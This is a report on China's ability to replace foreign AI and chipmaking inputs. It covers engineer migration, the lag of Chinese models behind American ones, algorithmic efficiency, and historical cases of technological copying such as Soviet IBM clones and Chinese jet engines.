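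An AI researcher may know which of ten promising ideas worked, or which training method breaks down in very large models. After changing employers, the researcher can explain this to new colleagues in an afternoon, and they can test it within days if they have enough chips.

A chip process has hundreds of steps. Different specialists look after them, and no single engineer fully understands them all. Suppose there are 500 steps and each can ruin a die independently. To raise its yield from 3% to 95%, a factory has to raise the share of dies that survive each step from 99.3% to 99.99%, which means cutting losses per step about 70-fold. Real losses are less evenly spread, so an expert who recognises the few worst steps can still save a factory years.

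### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC and became one of its leading process engineers. In July 2011 he joined Samsung with 10 to 20 other TSMC engineers, according to Business Next. Samsung was working on a 20 nm process, but Liang had it go straight from 28 nm to 14 nm. In 2015 Samsung announced its 14 nm process ahead of TSMC's equivalent and won back part of Apple's business.

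SMIC hired Liang in 2017. He agreed to come only if he could handpick 200 Taiwanese and South Korean engineers, and SMIC's recruiters spent over a year in a hotel in Hsinchu, TSMC's home city, hiring them. SMIC's 28 nm yield then rose from 60% to over 80%, but its Taiwanese competitor UMC reached 98%.

The best-known claim about Liang, made in DiskMFR's *Liang Mengsong*, a vendor's blog post, is that he raised SMIC's 14 nm yield from 3% to over 95% in 298 days. Zafar's *SMIC Rumored To Have Achieved 95% 14nm Chip Yield* reported that some experts doubted the 95% figure because 14 nm was still a small part of SMIC's business. A yield is also hard to interpret without the die size. With 0.5 random defects per square centimetre, 95% of 10 mm² test chips would work, but only 61% of 100 mm² phone processors.

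The production dates are better evidence. AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* reported that SMIC began making these chips in volume in November 2019. That was about two years after Liang arrived. In late 2020 Liang wrote that his team had finished developing the 7 nm process. DigiTimes counts five process generations between SMIC's 28 nm and 7 nm. TSMC took seven years, from 2011 to 2018, to go from 28 nm to 7 nm production, but it had to work out how to do this before anyone else had.

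Liang's former boss at TSMC, Chiang Shang-yi, had far less effect in China. Chiang joined a start-up, Hongxin Semiconductor, which failed, and then spent a year as SMIC's vice-chairman. The United States imposed sanctions on SMIC three days after he took the job, according to South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip veteran calls working for China's top foundry SMIC*, and he later called joining the company foolish. Both men knew TSMC's methods, but Liang had his own large team and a factory full of foreign machines. In 2017 SMIC lacked know-how more than anything else, so adding it produced results quickly.

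Huawei seems to have hired on a similar scale. *Star Hostage* (2025) found dozens of former TSMC specialists in technical jobs at Huawei by searching profiles on MaiMai, a Chinese professional network. The search was limited, so the real number is probably higher. At an industry forum in March 2026, Chinese chip executives still complained of staff shortages, according to *Chinese chip industry leaders say AI demand is straining equipment* (Tom's Hardware).

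### ASML's former engineers

In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, asked seven industry experts what China most needed to build competitive chipmaking equipment. They ranked people with technical know-how first. According to AI Futures Project and The Substrate, the experts gave know-how about as much weight as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. The panel was small, but later events support its ranking.

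CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for foreign toolmakers. Few returned to China, but those who did often got top jobs. In 2019, China began recruiting aggressively, offering help with buying a home and signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The EUV project in Shenzhen hired recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, who had fewer professional ties to lose. One recruit was given an identification card under a false name and found former colleagues there who were also using aliases. People close to the project told Reuters that copying ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without these veterans.

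The project is also trying to make the veterans' skills teachable. A camera films each desk where recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them, and those who succeed get a bonus. This could preserve know-how that would otherwise be lost when a veteran retires.

Hiring ASML's engineers would not reproduce its supplier network, though. An ASML engineer knows what a mirror has to do and how to judge its quality, but the people who know how to polish and coat it work for Zeiss. ASML's thousands of other suppliers also have expertise that its own engineers lack. To copy the network, China would have to recruit teams from many companies, and those teams would need the suppliers' specialised machines.

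CSET treats components, and testing in working chip factories, as needs separate from know-how. The veterans probably saved the Shenzhen project years of work on its prototype, but they can help much less with its optics.

### Where AI researchers train and work

AI research doesn't need such a network, and China now trains many of its own researchers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. The Hoover Institution published their update in June 2026.

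| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Researchers | 223 | 356 |
| Researchers with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Share who had only worked or studied in China | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Researchers who had ever had a US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per researcher | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 63% of the researchers with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. DeepSeek evidently built a leading lab mostly from people with little or no American training. But foreign experience was more common among the 31 core researchers who worked on all seven papers, only ten of whom had spent their whole careers in China. The 80 researchers with American affiliations were also the most cited group.

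The update also found that 70.3% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. A high share was almost certain because everyone in the sample had written a paper for a Chinese company, so the figure isn't strong evidence of an exodus from the United States.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) starts with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and follows the 100 who had graduated from Chinese universities and were at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. On average, the United States therefore lost fewer than 2% of this group to China each year.

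A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Two others took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies.

Where new researchers start out has changed more. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Yet the United States still relies heavily on people from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The United States could lose its advantage by attracting fewer young researchers, even if nearly everyone already there stays.

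### Hiring between AI labs

Former employees have repeatedly built rivals to the labs they left. A group from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests in March 2024. xAI, founded in 2023 with researchers from several leading labs, released a competitive model, Grok 3, in February 2025. Both companies also raised billions of dollars for chips, so two to three years is a fair estimate of the time needed to catch up only if the newcomer is well funded.

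Meta made the most expensive attempt to buy this kind of advantage. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and that summer the company set up a new lab under Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. It recruited from OpenAI, Google, Apple and others. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At least two recruits went back to OpenAI within about a month. In October, Meta cut around 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division.

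Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the lab opened. The model was competitive on many tests, though Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and long agent tasks. Meta already had huge data centres, so the result fits the pattern at SMIC that new people help quickly when everything else is in place. But Meta was also spending about $70 billion a year, mostly on data centres and chips, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the recruits. OpenAI lost several senior researchers to Meta but still released GPT-5 in August 2025.

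### Visas, exit bans and contracts

Both governments have made it harder for skilled people to move. Chinese students have faced long visa delays in the United States since 2018. In a 2021 survey of university researchers there who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Since September 2025, a new H-1B work visa for someone abroad has cost employers an extra $100,000. The American export controls of October 2022 also limit what Americans can do for Chinese chipmakers.

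China has gone further and stopped some people from leaving. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on anyone officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Leading researchers at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission to travel. 정 relays a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need it too. A Ukrainian summary of the same report links the tighter controls to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, a deal Beijing forced Meta to undo.

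Exit bans will probably keep some experts in China, but they may also encourage ambitious graduates to leave before they become important enough to stop. An engineer at ASML or TSMC may also hesitate to take a job in China if they might never be allowed to leave.

A Singapore-based researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. As a result, he said, tacit knowledge would stop moving between countries. This would hurt chipmaking more than AI research, because chipmakers need whole teams of mid-career engineers.

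Contracts have been a weak barrier. Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but by then Samsung's 14 nm process was in production. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing. European privacy law also limits how far ASML can track people who leave. The Netherlands now plans to have research institutions screen staff before giving them access to sensitive technology.

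Broad restrictions can hurt the country that imposes them. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. CSET recommends using this rule sparingly because most Chinese engineers at foreign toolmakers stay abroad and contribute to their employers' lead.

### AI agents in place of researchers

METR, a non-profit, tests AI models on tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. In its original results, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated this work in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's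 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

Models are weaker when the work calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lab that lacks good programmers can therefore use agents to make up much of the difference, but it still needs people who can choose what to work on.

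A survey at Anthropic supports this. In August 2025, 132 of its engineers and researchers said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and got about 50% more done. Such estimates can be badly wrong, though. In a METR experiment earlier that year, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Newsroom America reports that the speedup may be a factor of two. Readers can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. If so, rivals could use some of Anthropic's most valuable know-how just by reading it, which means that this know-how is not tacit.

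Agents replace people with computing power, so they help most where chips are plentiful. The time a research project takes is roughly:

total time = human work / speed-up from agents + time spent running experiments

Suppose a project at a leading lab takes eight months of human work and two months of experiments. If agents cut the human work to three months, the whole project takes five months instead of ten. A rival with equally good people but a fifth of the chips would spend ten months on the same experiments. Agents would cut its total from 18 months to 13, making it only 1.4 times as fast as before. The leader would go from 1.8 times as fast as its rival to 2.6 times. The agents themselves also need chips, which leaves the rival even fewer for experiments.

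It is unclear how soon a shortage of chips would hold back the leaders too. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speed-up from extra AI labour rules out the most pessimistic views, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

Chip and equipment engineers will be harder to replace because their designs have to be physically made. An agent might propose a new mirror coating for an EUV machine in minutes, but Zeiss would still need months to make the mirror. Coding agents can already help with the millions of lines of code that EUV machines run on, and better simulations could replace some physical tests.

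## How far behind are the models built with substitutes?

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best public American ones, and the gap has probably grown since. Chinese labs stay this close partly because training methods spread quickly and the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. The lag is longer on tests with secret questions, and longer still if we count models that American companies have not released. It is also a poor measure of what China could build without foreign inputs, since its leading labs still prefer Nvidia chips and several allegedly train their models on the outputs of American ones.

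### What the evaluators measured

Evaluators measure a lag in months by looking for an earlier American model that was equally good, but scores rarely match exactly. Suppose American models scored 50 in January and 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 55 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if matched to the January model and three if matched to the July one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 55 in April, which gives a lag of six months. The blogger scaling01 prefers this last method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

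Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of mathematics, science, software and hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the best open-weight model of June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks.

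| Evaluator | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, level with GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

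Comparing open-weight with closed models is nearly the same as comparing Chinese with American ones, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI's four-month estimate is lenient because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the estimate rises to six months. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points and the frontier's rise at 14 points a year, which suggests a lag of nearly seven months.

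News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites 6% for June from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October. Such figures can make a large difference look small. If one model solves 97% of tasks and another solves 94%, they are three points apart, but the second fails twice as often.

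The size of the gap depends heavily on the task, as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

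The gap seems to have widened in the autumn. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported on 8 December that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, which also combines many tests. The gap had been 4 points in January and 12 about a month earlier. Part of the rise since January comes from a harder version of the index, with more secret questions and long agent tasks. The latest six points came from new releases, which raised the top American score by seven points and the top Chinese score by one.

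Nobody has yet converted the 18 points into a lag in months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag at up to nine months in late November. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives only 93 days, but that is how long Moonshot took to match one American model. Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points.

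### o1 and R1

The best-known case of fast copying took about four months. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI published charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more thinking time, but it kept the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between o1-mini (137), one of the September models, and the full o1 released in December (143).

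DeepSeek's method was a simple form of reinforcement learning with automatic grading. Training favoured the answers that beat the average of a group written for the same problem:

advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

In a first experiment, DeepSeek applied this to its V3 model without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

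DeepSeek had done some of the work before September 2024, though. It had published this form of reinforcement learning that February, and V3 was ready by December. OpenAI had also been working on reasoning since at least 2023, so DeepSeek was well over a year behind OpenAI's internal work. OpenAI's next step, o3, took longer to match. It was released in April 2025, and Epoch AI found in December that no Chinese model had yet passed it. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

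### How methods spread

Published papers can let others copy a method cheaply. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced its basic effect in a small model for about $30. American labs now publish much less about how they train their best models, so Chinese papers have become an important source for everyone else.

Other developers can learn a model's structure from its released weights and train the model further. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design very close to DeepSeek-V3's. But weights don't reveal the training data or the failed experiments that led to the final recipe. People who change jobs bring some of this knowledge with them, which is one reason new labs have caught up in two or three years.

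Knowing that something works also saves time. Suppose a lab has eight plausible research directions, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. The lab would need nine months on average to find the right one by testing them one at a time in random order. A lab that knew which direction had worked elsewhere would need only two. In 2024 OpenAI gave its rivals roughly this kind of information about reasoning models just by releasing one and publishing charts of its performance.

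### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Algorithmic efficiency is how capable a model a developer can build with a given amount of computing. Better model designs, data and training methods improve it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many.

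If the computing needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

operations needed = original operations / *g*^*t*

Some laws use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. If the computing needed for a given result fell threefold each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

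| Estimate | Fall per year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 7 × 10²³ |

Actual models fit the middle of this range. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with less than a sixth of the computing. This means the computing needed for a given score fell 2.8-fold a year, or somewhat more given DeepSeek-V3's higher score.

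Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains since 2012 depend on scale, so they are much larger for big training runs than for small ones.

### Who gets there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that better efficiency lets more actors reach a given capability. But those with the most compute can use the better methods too, so they usually reach new capabilities first. Followers therefore keep reaching the leaders' old milestones without necessarily catching up. The main exception is tasks with a performance ceiling, where the leaders have no room left to improve.

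DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2 were trained with almost the same amount of computing, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. In the ten months between them, DeepSeek's score on Epoch AI's index rose by about five points, a rate of about six a year. The frontier score rose by 14 points a year, while American labs spent far more on computing.

### Do hardware restrictions barely matter?

The short lag is the main reason to think export controls don't hold Chinese labs back. In hacking, open-weight models lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025 but by four to seven in mid-2026, even though the controls stayed in force. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts see distillation as only part of the explanation for the short lag. Bloomberg Intelligence credits a leaner approach to computing, according to ChinaTechNews.

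DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 American export rules and could legally sell to China until October 2023. The models' success shows that the early controls were weak, but it doesn't show that a lab can do without Nvidia.

Efficiency also can't fully explain how short the lag is. If two developers have equally good methods but different amounts of computing, the follower needs this long to match the leader:

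lag in years = log(leader's computing / follower's computing) / log(*g*)

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computing by Epoch AI's estimates. If efficiency triples each year, that alone would have taken 2.2 years to make up an elevenfold difference in computing. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI may have used its chips less efficiently than Moonshot, Kimi's developer. If neither explains the difference, Moonshot had better methods, learned from American models' outputs, or trained for the benchmarks more than for general ability. In either of the last two cases, a short lag on benchmarks would be poor evidence that chips are unimportant.

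Chinese developers say that chips matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computing power. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

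Companies have an interest in blaming a shortage for their lag, especially when they want more state support. But Rhodium Group finds the same complaint across China's leading developers, and the complaint is consistent with estimates of chip supply. Huxiu cites a calculation that OpenAI has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power.

### Do benchmarks understate the gap?

Public benchmarks probably understate the lag by a few months. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, and some of those questions end up in the training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern.

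| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Public | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Attacking browser software (ExploitBench) | Public | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

Secrecy is only part of the reason, since ExploitBench is public and also shows a wide gap. The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models, and long, difficult tasks separate them much better.

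Distillation could make the gap wider in some skills than in others. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. American companies block many requests for attack code, so anyone distilling their models can collect fewer good examples of it than of web design. This is a guess, and Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos in hacking counts against it.

Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, which Chinese companies have trouble getting or cannot legally buy. A score from a well-equipped laboratory shows what one copy can do, but not whether China could run a million of them. Price gives some indication of whether it could. In July, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for an equally capable Claude model. By December, GLM-5.4 cost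 $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, five times as much as OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Huxiu. A shortage of chips may have contributed to this gap, but GLM-5.4 may also just need more tokens to finish a task.

Some errors instead make the gap look larger than it is. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

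Unreleased American models are probably the largest hidden part of the gap. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, notes that Anthropic had Mythos internally by February 2026, while Chinese labs seem to release models within weeks of finishing them. The public got Fable 5, a version of Mythos with heavy safeguards, only in June. Sentinel, a group of forecasters that monitors global risks, puts the chance that a Chinese model will match Fable 5 by March 2027 at 73%, counting a score of 160 on Epoch AI's index as a match. A Chinese model that reached that score in March 2027 would be nine months behind Fable 5 and 13 months behind the first internal version of Mythos.

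## Why do some parts take decades to copy and others months?

A part is quick to copy when it consists of information and a computer can check the result. It can take decades when people can learn to make it only through many slow physical tests and their suppliers have to learn too. AI will probably shorten the slow cases by a few years, and could shorten them by much more if automated laboratories also speed up building and testing.

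### Six factors

Most of a replacement programme consists of trial and error, so a rough model of its length is:

replacement time = number of rounds × (time to design each round + time to build and test it)

Anyone who can copy an input as a file skips nearly all the rounds of trial and error needed to reproduce it. A downloaded open-weight model works exactly like the original, but a company with a perfect drawing of an EUV mirror still has to learn how to polish one. Companies without tacit knowledge need more rounds because they have to rediscover what experienced engineers already know.

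Specialist suppliers also go through their own rounds of development, and a machine can't be finished until the slowest supplier delivers. Suppose a machine needs 20 difficult components, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready within ten years. The chance that all 20 will be ready by then is only 12% (0.9^20).

The time per test ranges from minutes for a kernel to months for a wafer. If a program can score each attempt, a computer can try thousands of versions without waiting for an expert. Customers who accept an inferior version pay for the maker's practice and find faults that its own engineers would miss.

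The table scores each input on each factor, from 0 (the factor makes copying faster) to 2 (it makes copying much slower). The times are how long it takes to reach large-scale use.

| Input | Not a file | Tacit knowledge | Suppliers | Slow tests | Hard to check | Customers refuse | Total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 18 to 25 years |
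| HBM | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 5 to 6 years |
| Advanced packaging | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | About 3 years |
| Skilled people (AI researchers) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 to 3 years |
| Training software | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | About 7 years |
| Training data | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Under 2 years |

Training software is an obvious exception. Huawei needed about seven years from the release of CANN, which is probably longer than HBM will take. But Chinese labs could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022, so they had little reason to struggle with CANN before then. Counting from that date, the software took about three years. How long copying takes can therefore depend as much on how hard an actor tries as on the technology.

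These scores are rough judgments by someone who already knew the copying times, so the good match for the other five inputs is weak evidence, and older cases are a fairer test.

### Soviet copies of IBM's computers

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Soviet Union announced its Ryad computers in 1967, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR*, and modelled them on IBM's System/360 to save time and money. But an earlier CIA memo, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, found the project at least three years behind schedule.

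The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when customers first received equivalent machines. Both generations of Soviet Ryad computers came seven to eight years after IBM's. The gap grew by about four years when the agency included quantity, quality and value for money. Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind American ones, and memory chips were three to five years behind.

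Software was much easier to copy than chips. The Soviet bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978, much of it with small changes. Soviet engineers could not copy American chips as directly, because they had to adapt each design to what their factories could make. Copying the software saved years of programming, but the computers still took just as long to arrive.

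Low production also slowed learning. Companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that the Soviet Union made 100 to 1,000 times fewer. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to large volumes, which let them quickly find the steps that ruined the most chips.

A factory in Yerevan shows why suppliers matter. A Japanese company built it to make plated-wire memory, an early type that used magnetically coated wires, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The plant could make 120 million bits a year. The equipment worked, but the Soviet metal was not good enough, so the plant made fewer than eight million bits in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity.

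Captive customers help a manufacturer improve only if it learns about its products' faults and has a reason to fix them. Soviet factories and ministries had to accept inferior computers, which should have given the makers plenty of practice. But managers worked to production quotas, often at the expense of quality, and heard too little from users about what went wrong.

### Nikon and Canon against GCA

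Nikon caught up with the American company GCA in about seven years. GCA announced its first stepper, a machine that prints the wafer one small area at a time and was the forerunner of the scanner, in 1978. Nikon delivered a stepper to a Japanese research project that same year and put one on sale in 1980, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *g-line stepper*. By 1985 the two companies had nearly equal shares of the stepper market.

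Canon and Nikon then overtook every American supplier. Pieczulewski (1995), in *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*, gives these shares of the world market for lithography equipment:

| Company | 1982 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikon | 13.5% | 37.9% |
| Canon | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| GCA | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Perkin-Elmer (SVGL by 1989) | 32.6% | 5.8% |

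Seven years is much faster than lithography's score, the highest of the six inputs, would suggest. This is partly because Nikon already had the skills that take longest to learn. It had made high-resolution lenses for microscopes since 1925 and very precise controls for telescopes. In the 1960s it had also supplied lenses for an earlier kind of chipmaking equipment. A company without that experience would have started decades behind Nikon. Steppers were also much simpler than today's EUV machines.

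Nikon also had demanding customers nearby who wanted it to succeed. Japanese memory makers were growing fast and disliked GCA's steppers, which broke down often and processed wafers slowly. They asked for machines that met their own standards, but GCA thought that whatever satisfied American chipmakers should satisfy them.

The Japanese government contributed less than is commonly believed. Its VLSI Project, which invited Nikon to develop a stepper, spent an average of $72 million a year for four years, and the state provided about half. Pieczulewski notes that Texas Instruments alone spent $96 million on research in 1977. The project also spent a quarter to a third of its money on American equipment. An embargo would have prevented those purchases, so the seven years Nikon took are a poor guide to what China can do in EUV.

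### China's jet engines

China's closest earlier parallel to EUV is its effort to build jet engines. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine. The two sides expected production to start in about ten years, but China did not make the engine independently until 2013, according to *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues. China had the drawings, the machines and help from Rolls-Royce, so the delay came mostly from a lack of know-how that none of these could supply.

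Copying without a licence was also slow. China began the WS-10 fighter engine in 1986 and drew heavily on a Russian design. It approved the engine for production in 2005, but early examples sometimes failed after a few dozen hours of flight, according to Air Power Asia's *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026). An engineer can measure the shape of a turbine blade but can't tell from it how the maker cast the metal to survive the heat.

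China began work on a more advanced engine, the WS-15, in the late 1990s. Its J-20 fighter is only now entering service with it, according to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*. The engine may be more powerful than the one in America's F-22, but nobody outside China knows how reliable it is. Holderness and colleagues found that earlier Chinese engines lasted at most a quarter as long as Western ones.

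Airliner engines face even slower tests, because an inferior version is unacceptable. China's CJ-1000A has to survive ice, water and bird strikes before regulators approve it. In *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, 于 (2026) expects approval in 2027 or 2028. Chinese regulators then have to test the C919 airliner again with its new engine, because they treat a change of engine as a major redesign.

Simpler products with similar technology took less time to copy. Holderness and colleagues put China's usual lag at about 30 years in jet engines and around 15 in ship turbines. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues more generally that complexity makes it harder for latecomers to catch up cheaply by copying. It contrasts China's trouble with fighters with the battleship race before the First World War, when Germany had its first battleship built to match Britain's *Dreadnought* in service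 by 1909, three years after the British ship.

The WS-15 suggests that their title may soon be out of date, but the engine still took more than 25 years to develop. Access to Russian engines may have added to the delay. The Chinese air force bought four AL-31Fs in 2001 and 45 in 2011, so domestic manufacturers did not have to meet all its needs.

### Etching and deposition tools

China has been much faster with machines that etch wafers and coat them with thin films. AMEC, one of its leading toolmakers, started in 2004 under Gerald Yin, who had worked for the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials. In 2015 the US government lifted its controls on a class of etching tools because Chinese companies could now supply comparable ones. By the end of 2018, TSMC had reportedly approved an AMEC etcher for its 5 nm process.

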